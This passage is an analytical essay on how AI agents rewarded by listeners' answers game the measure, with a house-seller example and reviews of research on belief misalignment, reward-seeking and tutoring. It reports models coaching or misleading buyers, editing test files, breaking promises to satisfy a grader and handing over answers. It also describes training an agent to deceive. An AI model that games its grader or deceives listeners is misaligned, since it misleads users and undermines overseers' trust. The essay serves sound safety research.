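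The house example shows the same switch. Suppose the seller receives 1 for each correct answer, and a buyer answers correctly only if the seller has explained the fact. With two random questions, explaining any one of the five facts brings the seller an expected 0.4. If each explanation costs 0.3, the seller gains 0.1 per fact and explains all five. With two announced questions, it gains 0.7 from each of the two facts they cover and explains only those. If each explanation costs 0.5, the seller would lose 0.1 per fact under random questions, so it explains nothing. Under announced questions, it still gains 0.5 from each of the two covered facts and explains both.

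The switching point depends on how often uninformed buyers guess correctly. If they are right half the time, an explanation is worth only 0.2 under random questions, so the seller explains nothing even at a cost of 0.3. With two announced questions, it still explains two facts.

The designer can also raise the reward. At a cost of 0.5, any reward above 1.25 per correct answer makes the seller explain all five facts under random questions. A school has to pay for the increase, while the designer of an AI system only changes a number in the training program. But a higher reward also makes coaching more profitable.

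Explaining a fact may take up a few sentences of an AI seller's short conversation with a buyer, or it may reduce the seller's reward elsewhere. Suppose that explaining each of four facts lowers the seller's reward by 0.1, while admitting that there is no backyard lowers it by 0.5 because the buyer is then less likely to visit. If the researcher picks two questions at random from the five facts, explaining any one fact is worth 0.4 before these losses, so the seller omits the backyard and explains the other four. If the researcher always asks about the backyard and draws the second question from the remaining four facts, explaining the backyard is worth 1 and explaining each other fact is worth 0.25, so the seller explains all five. This is a mixed form of Lazear's advice, in which the researcher announces the question that the agent has most reason to avoid and picks the rest at random.

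### Agents that do not mind risk

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the advice to keep tests unpredictable to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of a field the examiners would choose. They also cite critics of England's National Health Service, which scored hospitals on published lists of indicators. The critics wanted more randomness, as in unseen examinations. In their model, Ederer and colleagues find that such uncertainty works only on some agents.

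In the model, an agent works on two tasks, one of which is slightly harder for the agent, and only the agent knows which. Effort on one task can fully replace effort on the other, and pay rises in proportion to measured performance. The employer wants both tasks done. If the employer announces equal rates of pay, the agent does only the easier task, however small the difference. Ederer and colleagues prove that even if the agent can choose from a menu of announced contracts of this kind, no menu leads both types of agent (those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier) to work on both tasks.

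Now suppose the employer leaves it to a coin toss which task to pay for, and the agent has to work before learning the result. An agent that dislikes risk will insure itself by working on both. Let λ be the cost of effort on the dearer task relative to the cheaper one, β the pay per unit of performance, and r the agent's aversion to risk. If the agent works on both tasks, the gap between its two efforts is

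ln λ / (rβ).

With λ = 1.25 and β = 1, an agent with risk aversion r = 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. With r = 1, it puts in 0.32 and 0.10. With r = 0.5, it ignores the harder task, as a risk-neutral agent always does.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, so it produces an agent indifferent to risk. The seller with ten units of effort was also indifferent to risk, yet random questions led it to inform the buyer evenly. The results differ because the model by Ederer and colleagues assumes that each further unit of effort adds the same amount of performance, so nothing stops the agent from concentrating on the easier task. The house example assumes diminishing returns, which is more realistic for beliefs.

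A designer might still try to make the seller averse to risk, for instance by paying 1.5 for one correct answer and 2 for two. When answers are simply right or wrong, this weakens the seller's incentive to explain everything. If the seller already explains everything except the backyard, explaining the backyard too adds 0.4 to its expected reward when each correct answer pays 1, but only 0.2 under the new scheme. Ederer and colleagues make a related point about a model by MacDonald and Marx, in which effort changes the chance of success on a task rather than the level of performance. In that model, random rewards give even a risk-averse agent no reason to balance its efforts.

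MacDonald and Marx find that an employer who needs both tasks done should tie the rewards for them together. If the researcher gives a reward of 2 only when both random answers are correct, a seller that already explains the other four facts gains 0.8 by explaining the backyard, which outweighs the 0.5 it loses from fewer visits. But a seller that explains nothing early in training gains nothing from explaining one fact, so a learner that improves by small steps may never start explaining.

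Human agents also demand higher pay for bearing uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced scheme is therefore better if the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, or if the agent is not risk-averse enough. An AI seller does not need this extra pay. But a designer who rewards visits usually knows which facts the seller has reason to omit, and it is better to announce the questions about those facts.

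### Why a secret questionnaire doesn't stay secret

Keeping one good questionnaire secret works for a single conversation, but training repeats the conversation thousands of times, with rewards that depend on the questions.

Suppose the secret questionnaire covers the size and the garage, and early in training the seller explains each of the five facts with probability one half. Its average score is 1.5 when it explains the garage and 0.5 when it doesn't. The average is 1 whether or not it explains the basement. After 100 conversations, the difference of 1 for the garage is about ten times its standard error. Even if the seller draws no conclusion from this, explanations of the garage become more frequent because they come with higher reward, while explanations of the basement disappear because they take effort and bring no reward. The trained seller therefore behaves as if the researcher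 had announced the two questions at the start.

If the researcher draws new questions for every conversation, the averages differ by 0.4 for every fact, and the seller has no fixed pair to learn through training. But training still reveals the list the researcher draws from in the same way, so a seller trained long enough will neglect whatever is missing from the list, even if nobody ever shows it the list.

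### How held-out questions wear out

The researcher can also keep some questions out of training and use these *held-out questions* to check whether the agent's effect on beliefs extends beyond the training questions. If buyers do well on questions about size and garage but badly on held-out questions about noise and basement, the seller has learned to improve answers only to the questions used in training. Tutoring experiments use a version of this check by giving students an unseen variant of a problem they have practiced.

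Held-out questions lose their value with repeated use, even if the agent never trains on them. A researcher who repeatedly checks the held-out scores and adjusts the training is selecting for agents that do well on those particular questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect with artificial data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. The attributes were unrelated to the label, so no method could predict it in new cases with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training cases and kept only those that also correlated strongly enough, and in the same direction, in the held-out cases. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a prediction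 rule, which was over 63% accurate on both the training and the held-out cases. The held-out cases could not reveal that the rule was no better than chance, because the analyst had used them to choose its attributes.

A researcher is in the analyst's position when they try many changes to a seller, keep each one that improves the held-out score, and combine them. Each small improvement may be due to chance, and combining the changes adds up any chance gains.

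Dwork and colleagues limit the damage by restricting what the analyst learns from each look. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Adapted to the seller, it would work as follows:

1. The researcher submits a version of the seller, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training questions and on the held-out questions.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training average. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
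3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good prediction rule. Dwork and colleagues also prove that the number of safe looks at the held-out data can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of the number of held-out cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal for the same problem, treats this limit on overfitting as a limitation of the method.

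The guarantee requires far more cases than any questionnaire has. Only distinct questions count, because putting the same 50 questions to a million buyers does not reveal how the seller would do on others. Dwork and colleagues apply a standard inequality that bounds the chance of an error above τ by 2e^(−2τ²n). Under this bound, estimating the average score to within five points with 95% confidence takes 738 randomly drawn questions, even if none are reused. With 50 questions, the margin is 19 points. For Thresholdout, their theorem requires about 1.4 million cases to guarantee 100 answers within ten points at the same confidence, if the budget allows a single overfit. In their experiments, they used weaker settings than the proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The method is still sensible for a questionnaire, but its guarantee is not usable there.

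The other algorithm, SparseValidate, shows more simply why revealing little helps. It returns only pass or fail, and stops after a set number of failures. Suppose a researcher has made 20 checks and is about to make another. Without a limit on failures, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories of results, and the researcher may have adapted the seller to any of them. If the algorithm allows at most two failures, there are only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. Suppose also that the next check would have a one in ten million chance of misleading a researcher who had seen no earlier results. The chance that it misleads this researcher is at most that probability multiplied by the number of histories, which is about one in ten without the limit and about one in 47,000 with it.

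These methods detect a seller that does well only on particular questions. If the seller's coaching works for any question, the training and held-out averages rise together, and Thresholdout detects no gap between them. Held-out questions must also come from the same source as the questions that matter. If the researcher writes 100 questions without thinking of the foundation and sets 50 aside, neither half will include a question about it.

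### How many questions are enough

Lang and Forré study a related problem and give an exact condition for when a person's ratings determine what that person values. In their framework, a person likes or dislikes each feature of a situation to an unknown degree. The person's rating of an observation is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. They assume that the researcher knows the person's beliefs and wants to infer the values. They call the model of the person's beliefs *complete* if any two sets of values that would produce the same ratings also agree about every possible situation. This holds whenever the true features of every possible situation are a weighted sum of the feature patterns that the person believed they saw.

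In one of their examples, a child named Alice rates four stories. The unknowns are how much she likes rule-breaking (w₁), non-linear storytelling (w₂), scariness (w₃) and moral lessons (w₄). The stories contain these features in different amounts, and her ratings give four equations:

- w₁ + w₄ = −3
- w₂ + w₄ = 1
- w₃ + w₄ = 0
- 3w₂ + 2w₄ = 4

The only solution is w₁ = −2, w₂ = 2, w₃ = 1 and w₄ = −1. If the researcher already knows that a child's liking for scariness is always the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons, the researcher doesn't need the third story.

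In a questionnaire, the buyer's beliefs are the unknowns, and the researcher chooses what each question measures. The same algebraic condition applies if each answer is a weighted sum of beliefs. The answers then determine every belief that matters if and only if each of those beliefs is a weighted sum of what the questions measure. The researcher needs at least five questions to determine five independent beliefs, but four are enough if a buyer who believes in the garage always disbelieves in the backyard to the same extent.

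Leaving out a question because another answer predicts it is unsafe once the agent trains on the score. Ordinary buyers may infer from a garage that there is no backyard, but a seller that wants visits and knows that the questionnaire covers only the garage can gain by describing the garage correctly and then suggesting a backyard with talk of summer evenings outdoors. The researcher can safely leave out the backyard question only if the connection between the two beliefs holds for every combination of beliefs the seller can produce, which is much harder to establish than a correlation in a survey of buyers.

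Lang and Forré's condition also requires the researcher to know how the person forms beliefs from what they observe, but those beliefs need not be true. In another of their examples, a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. The ratings then don't show whether the reviewer minds such flaws, but the researcher can find out by adding a piece of code with a flaw that the reviewer does notice. A questionnaire can likewise be useful despite errors, as long as the researcher knows what they are. If buyers always report probabilities ten points too low, the researcher can add ten points. This correction fails when the seller changes how buyers report during the conversation, because the researcher then no longer knows how their answers relate to their beliefs.

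If a questionnaire only just satisfies the condition, small errors in the answers can also change the result substantially. If Alice rates the second story 2 instead of 1, the solution becomes w₁ = −5, w₂ = 0, w₃ = −2 and w₄ = 2, and the researcher concludes that she dislikes scary stories and enjoys moral lessons. Buyers' reported probabilities are surely off by comparable amounts, so a researcher needs more questions than the minimum. The researcher can ask each buyer just two of them, drawn at random, as long as the whole list satisfies the condition.

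### Separating the answers from the agent

A longer or less predictable list of questions does little against a seller that changes how buyers answer. To address this, theorists have proposed ways to prevent the agent's influence from affecting its reward.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can interfere with the feedback they learn from. In decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor gives feedback on the other. If the executed action corrupts the supervisor's judgment, the corruption affects the rating of the other, independently chosen action, so it does not systematically favor the corrupting action.

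Suppose an honest speech deserves a rating of 0.7 and a coaching speech deserves 0.4, but anyone who has heard the coaching speech adds 0.5 to the next rating. In ordinary training the coaching speech receives 0.9 and wins. Under decoupled approval, a supervisor who has heard the coaching speech rates the honest one 1.2 and the coaching one 0.9. A supervisor who has heard the honest speech gives 0.7 and 0.4. The honest speech leads by 0.3 in both cases. In general, let a be the action that the agent carries out, b the one that the supervisor rates, A(b) the honest rating and c(a) the corruption. A standard training step multiplies the rating by the gradient of log π(b), where π(b) is the policy's probability of choosing b. The average contribution of the corruption is

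E[c(a)] · E[∇ log π(b)] = 0,

because a and b are independent and the second factor is always zero.

The proof assumes that the corruption is the same for every action the supervisor might rate. Suppose instead that the coaching speech persuades people only that speeches of its own kind deserve high marks, so it adds 0.5 to the rating of a coaching speech and nothing to other ratings. If the agent coaches with probability p, the coaching speech averages 0.4 + 0.5p, which exceeds 0.7 once p is above 0.6. An agent that starts with p below 0.6 will still learn to stop coaching, but one that starts above 0.6 will learn to coach every time.

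Decoupling has a more basic problem for a belief score, because the buyer would hear one speech and rate another. The buyer can say whether the other speech seems informative, but the researcher wanted to know what the buyer believes after talking with the seller, and those beliefs come from the speech the buyer heard. Decoupling prevents that speech from affecting its own reward, even by honestly informing the buyer. It suits a supervisor who knows the house and judges what sellers say, but that means grading the speech itself, which a belief score was supposed to improve on.

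The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues are more selective, since they remove only the reward for changing how the buyer understands or answers the questions, but they depend on the answer the buyer would have given if the seller had not influenced this. A researcher can approximate that answer for the word "spacious" by asking people who have never spoken to the seller what area makes a house spacious, then comparing it with the area the buyer expects. The seller's claims about local usage then don't affect the result. But the score now depends on how the buyer understands "area", and the seller may learn to suggest that it includes the garage. Numbers and concrete descriptions leave less room for such shifts than words like "spacious". No comparable calculation exists for the buyer's willingness to report honestly, because people who never met the seller cannot supply the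 answers this buyer held back.

The researcher could also put the questions to *separate observers*, people who never met the agent. If they read the transcript, they also read the hint about what attentive buyers write, and it may work on them too. If they instead answer after hearing the buyer describe the house in the buyer's own words, a trick can affect their answers only if the description passes it on. The description would probably leave out a memorized "no, yes, no", but also many of the buyer's real beliefs, which the buyer may not think to mention.

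If the separate observers receive only a list of the facts the seller stated, they never see the hints, so they aren't deceived. The talk of summer evenings contains no claim about a backyard, so it adds nothing to the list. An observer who starts out 50% sure of a backyard stays at 50%, with a squared error of 0.25. The buyer who heard the seller is 90% sure of a backyard that doesn't exist, with a squared error of 0.81, but the score no longer reflects that error.

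A safer countermeasure keeps the buyer as the observer and replaces only the interviewer. An interviewer with no connection to the seller gives the buyer less reason to be polite, and can also wait before asking the questions. This preserves the 0.81. But the buyer still comes to the interview with whatever the seller taught them about what the questions mean.

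## Experiments with a simulated listener and with known grader preferences

Theory can identify strategies that would raise a belief score, but only experiments can show whether training finds them. Abdulhai and colleagues came closest to the full arrangement. They used language models as both the buyer and the seller of the house, and trained the seller with a reward based on the buyer's beliefs. Their results show that such a reward can greatly change an agent's score, but they reveal less about Goodhart pressure because the score covered every fact that mattered in the task.

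### How far a conversation moves the buyer from the truth

The measure is called *belief misalignment*. It takes the buyer's error after the conversation, subtracts the error before it, and divides the difference by the number of times the seller spoke:

misalignment = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

Here φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, b₀ is the buyer's beliefs at the start, and bₙ is the buyer's beliefs after the seller's n-th utterance. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. A positive value means the conversation left the buyer further from the truth.

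In one example from the appendix, a house is big, stands in a quiet neighborhood and has a backyard, but has no garage or basement, so φ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). The buyer initially believes the house has all five features and is wrong about two. The seller answers honestly, and the buyer ends with no errors. Abdulhai and colleagues record three updates of the buyer's beliefs and divide the change in errors by three, which gives (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. The printed dialogue contains only two utterances by the seller, and dividing by two would give −1.

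The measure can detect omissions, which a count of false statements would miss. In a dialogue from another task, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The donor goes from two false beliefs to four, which gives a score of 0.25, although none of the worker's utterances counts as deceptive on its own.

In the examples, the language model that infers the listener's beliefs gives each one as 0 or 1, so a buyer who goes from 55% to 95% sure of a nonexistent backyard would look unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this model inconsistently. In one passage it is a separate model that is given the dialogue and the listener's private information. Elsewhere it is the judge that computes all their measures and is also given the true facts. A judge given the fact that there is no backyard might infer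 doubt that the buyer does not have. In either case, the buyer in the conversation does not fill in the questionnaire, so the experiment leaves out a human buyer's reasons to misreport, such as politeness.

### Agreement with human ratings

To check belief misalignment against human judgment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 annotators to rate 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for the share of utterances containing falsehoods. Deceptive regret, which adds up how much the listener's beliefs change in any direction, reached 0.738, even though it rises when a seller corrects a mistaken buyer. If the 60 dialogues are independent, the 95% interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the ranking of belief misalignment above deceptive regret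 is uncertain.

The annotators judged the dialogues as onlookers and were not asked what they would have believed about the house in the buyer's place, so the correlation does not show that the simulated beliefs resemble a human buyer's. Abdulhai and colleagues also report no human ratings of the trained seller's dialogues, where Goodhart pressure on the measure would be strongest.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared how eight models scored when told to lie about the house and when told to be honest about it. Five of them scored as less misleading when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, and that models trying to be honest added too many caveats. But a measure that tracked deception well should rarely rate models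 as more misleading when they are told to be honest, so the measure itself may be partly flawed.

### Training the seller

For the training experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used about 9,700 dialogue pairs from the house task and set aside another 2,400 for evaluation. They obtained the lowest misalignment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable. The table gives average scores, normalized to a range from 0 to 1.

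| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, rewarded for low misalignment only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

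The instruction-tuned model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, had a misalignment of 0.49. PPO training brought this down to 0.11, the 77.6% reduction that Abdulhai and colleagues report. Task reward also fell by a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the reduction came "without significant sacrifice to task performance". However, something about the training other than the push for honesty may have caused this loss, because the KTO seller rewarded only for the task also ended at 0.40, below both untrained models. Imitating filtered dialogues halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

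The text and tables are inconsistent on some basic facts. The starting model for training is listed as Llama-3.1-8B in the main text, Llama 3-8B in the results table, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 in the appendix. It is therefore unclear whether the trained model should be compared with the base model or the instruction-tuned one. The untrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a house score of 0.52 in the text but 0.67 and 0.68 in two tables.

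The seller had not trained on the evaluation dialogues, so memorizing conversations can't fully explain its good results there. But the evaluation used the same five features and the same measure as the training, and the same kind of simulated buyer, which had no reason to suspect deception. The evaluation therefore can't show whether the buyer would learn about an unsound foundation, or whether a wary human would end up with the same beliefs. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a test of beliefs about anything other than these five features. Abdulhai and colleagues deliberately kept the list of features short because the task was already complex and they wanted people to be able to rate the dialogues.

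The same setup could test whether a seller neglects beliefs that the questions don't cover. A researcher would train the seller with questions about three of the five features, then measure the listener's beliefs about all five, once with a reward for visits and once without. Theory predicts that the seller will neglect the other two features in both versions, and will actively deceive mainly in the version that rewards visits.

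### Longer conversations and smaller penalties

Dividing by the number of utterances also lets a deceptive seller lower its score by prolonging the conversation. Suppose the seller gives the buyer two false beliefs in four utterances, for a score of 2/4 = 0.5. Adding six utterances of small talk lowers the score to 2/10 = 0.2, although the buyer is as misinformed as before. Suppose the reward subtracts this score, and the two false beliefs add 0.3 to the reward by making a visit more likely. Deception then loses 0.2 in the short conversation and gains 0.1 in the long one. An honest seller has the opposite incentive. Correcting two errors gives a score of −0.5 in four utterances but only −0.2 in ten, so the shorter conversation gives it a higher reward.

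This follows from the formula and is not something Abdulhai and colleagues observed. They do not report how long the trained seller's conversations were, but the scores are weak evidence of it. In the house task, raw scores generally ranged from −1 to 0.5 before normalization. If the normalization maps this range evenly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that changes nothing scores 0.67, and the instruction-tuned model's 0.49 means it left the average buyer better informed. A buyer who went from five errors to none over ten utterances would score 0.33. An average of 0.11 would therefore require much shorter conversations, so part of the improvement could come from brevity.

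Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out the division, or by dividing each score by the largest value possible in a conversation of that length. Abdulhai and colleagues depart from the formula in one example, where a support agent leaves a customer with false beliefs about three of a laptop's five features. They give a score of 0.6, the share of false beliefs at the end, but the agent makes seven utterances, so the formula allows at most 3/7, or 0.43.

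### Rewarding false beliefs

A reward based on a listener's beliefs can train an agent to inform or to mislead. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward to train an agent to mislead. In its game, an attacker tries to find out, for example, which department and team an employee works in, and a defender tries to convince the attacker of a wrong answer. Both know the organization's structure. The attacker may also know the employee's division, which lets it catch a careless lie. The attacker writes down its beliefs at every turn. The defender earns a reward of 1 if the attacker ends the conversation confident that it has succeeded but holding a false belief. If the attacker has learned any new true fact, the reward is 0.

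The defender was Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and a prompted version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the attacker. Xiao and colleagues trained the defender on 225 scenarios and tested it on 75 others. When the attacker had some prior knowledge, the untrained defender fooled it in 13.2% of conversations. Training with a reward for fooling the attacker raised the rate to 34.4%. Rewarding the defender instead for correctly estimating what the attacker already knew raised the rate to 40.6%, and using both rewards raised it to 42.4%.

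The second reward gave no credit for deception, but the prompt still told the defender to use its estimate to mislead the attacker. The result therefore suggests that understanding a listener helps an agent with whatever it is trying to do. It doesn't show that this understanding makes an agent deceptive. For example, a seller that can tell what a buyer believes can use that knowledge to correct the buyer's errors or to leave false hopes in place.

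Unlike Abdulhai and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues also tested listeners that were absent from training. They gave Gemini 3 Flash new instructions to cross-examine the defender, to expect deception, or to pretend to know more than it did. The defender trained with both rewards fooled these attackers in 31.2%, 40.6% and 34.4% of the harder conversations, compared with 15.6%, 16.7% and 19.8% for the untrained defender. Much of the trained defender's skill therefore carried over to attackers with new instructions, though the underlying model was the same. Xiao and colleagues conclude that stronger attackers consistently lowered the fooling rate, but in their table the defender trained only to fool did better against two of the new attackers than against the original. Each rate rests on roughly 100 conversations, so small differences mean little.

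No people took part in the conversations, so the study does not show how well such a defender would deceive a human. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that others could build similar scenarios with the objectives reversed. A simpler danger with a belief score is that, if the researcher's answer key is wrong about the backyard, the seller gains by giving the buyer the same false belief.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

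In both experiments the agent adapted to rewards it received during training, so neither isolates the effect of knowing the measure. Tutoring experiments that give the tutor its scoring rubric come closer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what language models believed about their *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is close to λ in Wang and Huang's model, the degree to which an agent is driven by its evaluation.

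Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards the intended behavior. If the questionnaire covers the garage, a seller that wants to inform the buyer and a seller that wants a high score will both explain the garage. Højmark and colleagues separate the two motives by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's grader rewards programs that build lists with "comprehensions", a compact notation in the Python programming language, while users prefer explicit loops.
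2. The researchers train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The result is the gap between the two rates,

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

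If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its solutions and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in favor of the grader's preference. A model that follows the users' preferences has a negative gap. The documents describe what the grader and users prefer but not how an AI system responds, so the copies cannot simply imitate a described behavior.

The opposing preference is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early version, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and followed it for that reason. Similarly, a seller that hears of a question about the garage might conclude that buyers care about garages, and explain the garage for the buyers' sake.

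The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model may disbelieve such a statement or treat it as a test. In one of their transcripts, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Still, a prompt is sometimes enough. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that had to produce a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

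To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favored the grader.

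### Effects on coding style and honesty

The main experiment used four checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply responded more to any document about preferences. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other three sets that the researchers examined most closely.

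In a further test, of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but could complete the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
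|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs. The late checkpoint mostly sided with the grader against the leadership in both conditions. Its 87% rate is close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents that favored completion barely changed its behavior, while those that favored honesty changed it greatly. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate. In a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

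Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the altered gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning to do this seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader generally. If the same holds for belief scores, a seller that learns to coach buyers on one questionnaire may exploit the next one more readily.

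The evidence that the gap grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Bias in the documents could inflate the gap at any one checkpoint, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew when every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers did not check broadly for such changes on unrelated tasks. They adjusted the documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs in complex tasks. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean that the method failed.

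The copies received no reward for following the grader's supposed preferences, and learning about them from documents was enough to change their behavior. An AI seller might therefore adapt to a questionnaire it has never trained on if its training text describes that questionnaire. This sensitivity could also help the researcher. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a seller that believes any fact may be on the questionnaire could have a reason to explain them all. Nobody has tested either possibility with a belief score. A seller that informs buyers only because they may be questioned may also stop when it concludes that they won't be.

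## Experiments with tutors rewarded for a simulated student's test result

A tutor, like the seller of the house, talks to someone who answers questions afterward, and its reward depends on those answers. In the experiments below, a language model plays the student and takes a mathematics test instead of answering a questionnaire. The test measures skill rather than beliefs about a house, but the tutor has an obvious shortcut. In *handover*, it gives the student the solution instead of teaching the method, much as the teacher in Greenville gave out answers to the statewide test. The student can then pass a test on that problem without being able to solve the next one. Abdulhai and colleagues trained their seller on a single fixed set of questions, while the researchers who trained tutors also changed the test and recorded what the tutors did differently.

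### A retest on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor that later work calls TutorRL. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and used a pool of 10,000 mathematics problems. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which solved about a quarter of the problems without help. It was *frozen*, meaning training changed only the tutor. After a dialogue of at most 16 turns, the student wrote eight full solutions to the same problem with the whole dialogue in view. The *solve rate* is the share of these solutions that were correct.

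Another language model judged each dialogue, using two sets of instructions. One asked whether the tutor had revealed too much, and the other whether its messages were short, natural and respectful. Apart from small terms for formatting and for ending the conversation, the reward was

s − λ(1 − a),

where s is the solve rate, and a is 1 if every judgment was favorable and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is a number that the designer chooses, unrelated to the λ in Wang and Huang's model.

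Suppose that good hints bring the solve rate to 50%, that handover brings it to 90%, and that the judge catches 80% of handovers. With a penalty of λ for each handover caught, handover earns 0.9 − 0.8λ on average, and hints earn 0.5. Hints therefore earn more only if λ exceeds 0.5. On a harder problem, where hints bring the solve rate only to 10% and handover still brings it to 90%, λ has to exceed 1. No single penalty is right for every problem, so the designer has to find a compromise by trial and error.

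Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried six penalties and tested each tutor on 500 other problems. The table shows how many percentage points the simulated student's solve rate rose after the dialogue, and how often the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
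| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate of handover, although the tutor was instructed never to reveal the answer. In one dialogue, this tutor worked through every case of an equation in its opening message and gave the final sum. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the handover and lowered the solve rate by about five points. Results were uneven at higher penalties, where the tutor with λ = 1 did worse on both measures than the one with λ = 0.75. Differences between neighboring penalties may therefore be due to chance in individual training runs.

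A tutor can also satisfy the judge without helping much. When the researchers removed the solve rate from a variant of the reward, handover fell to 3.4%, but the solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than it did with the untrained model.

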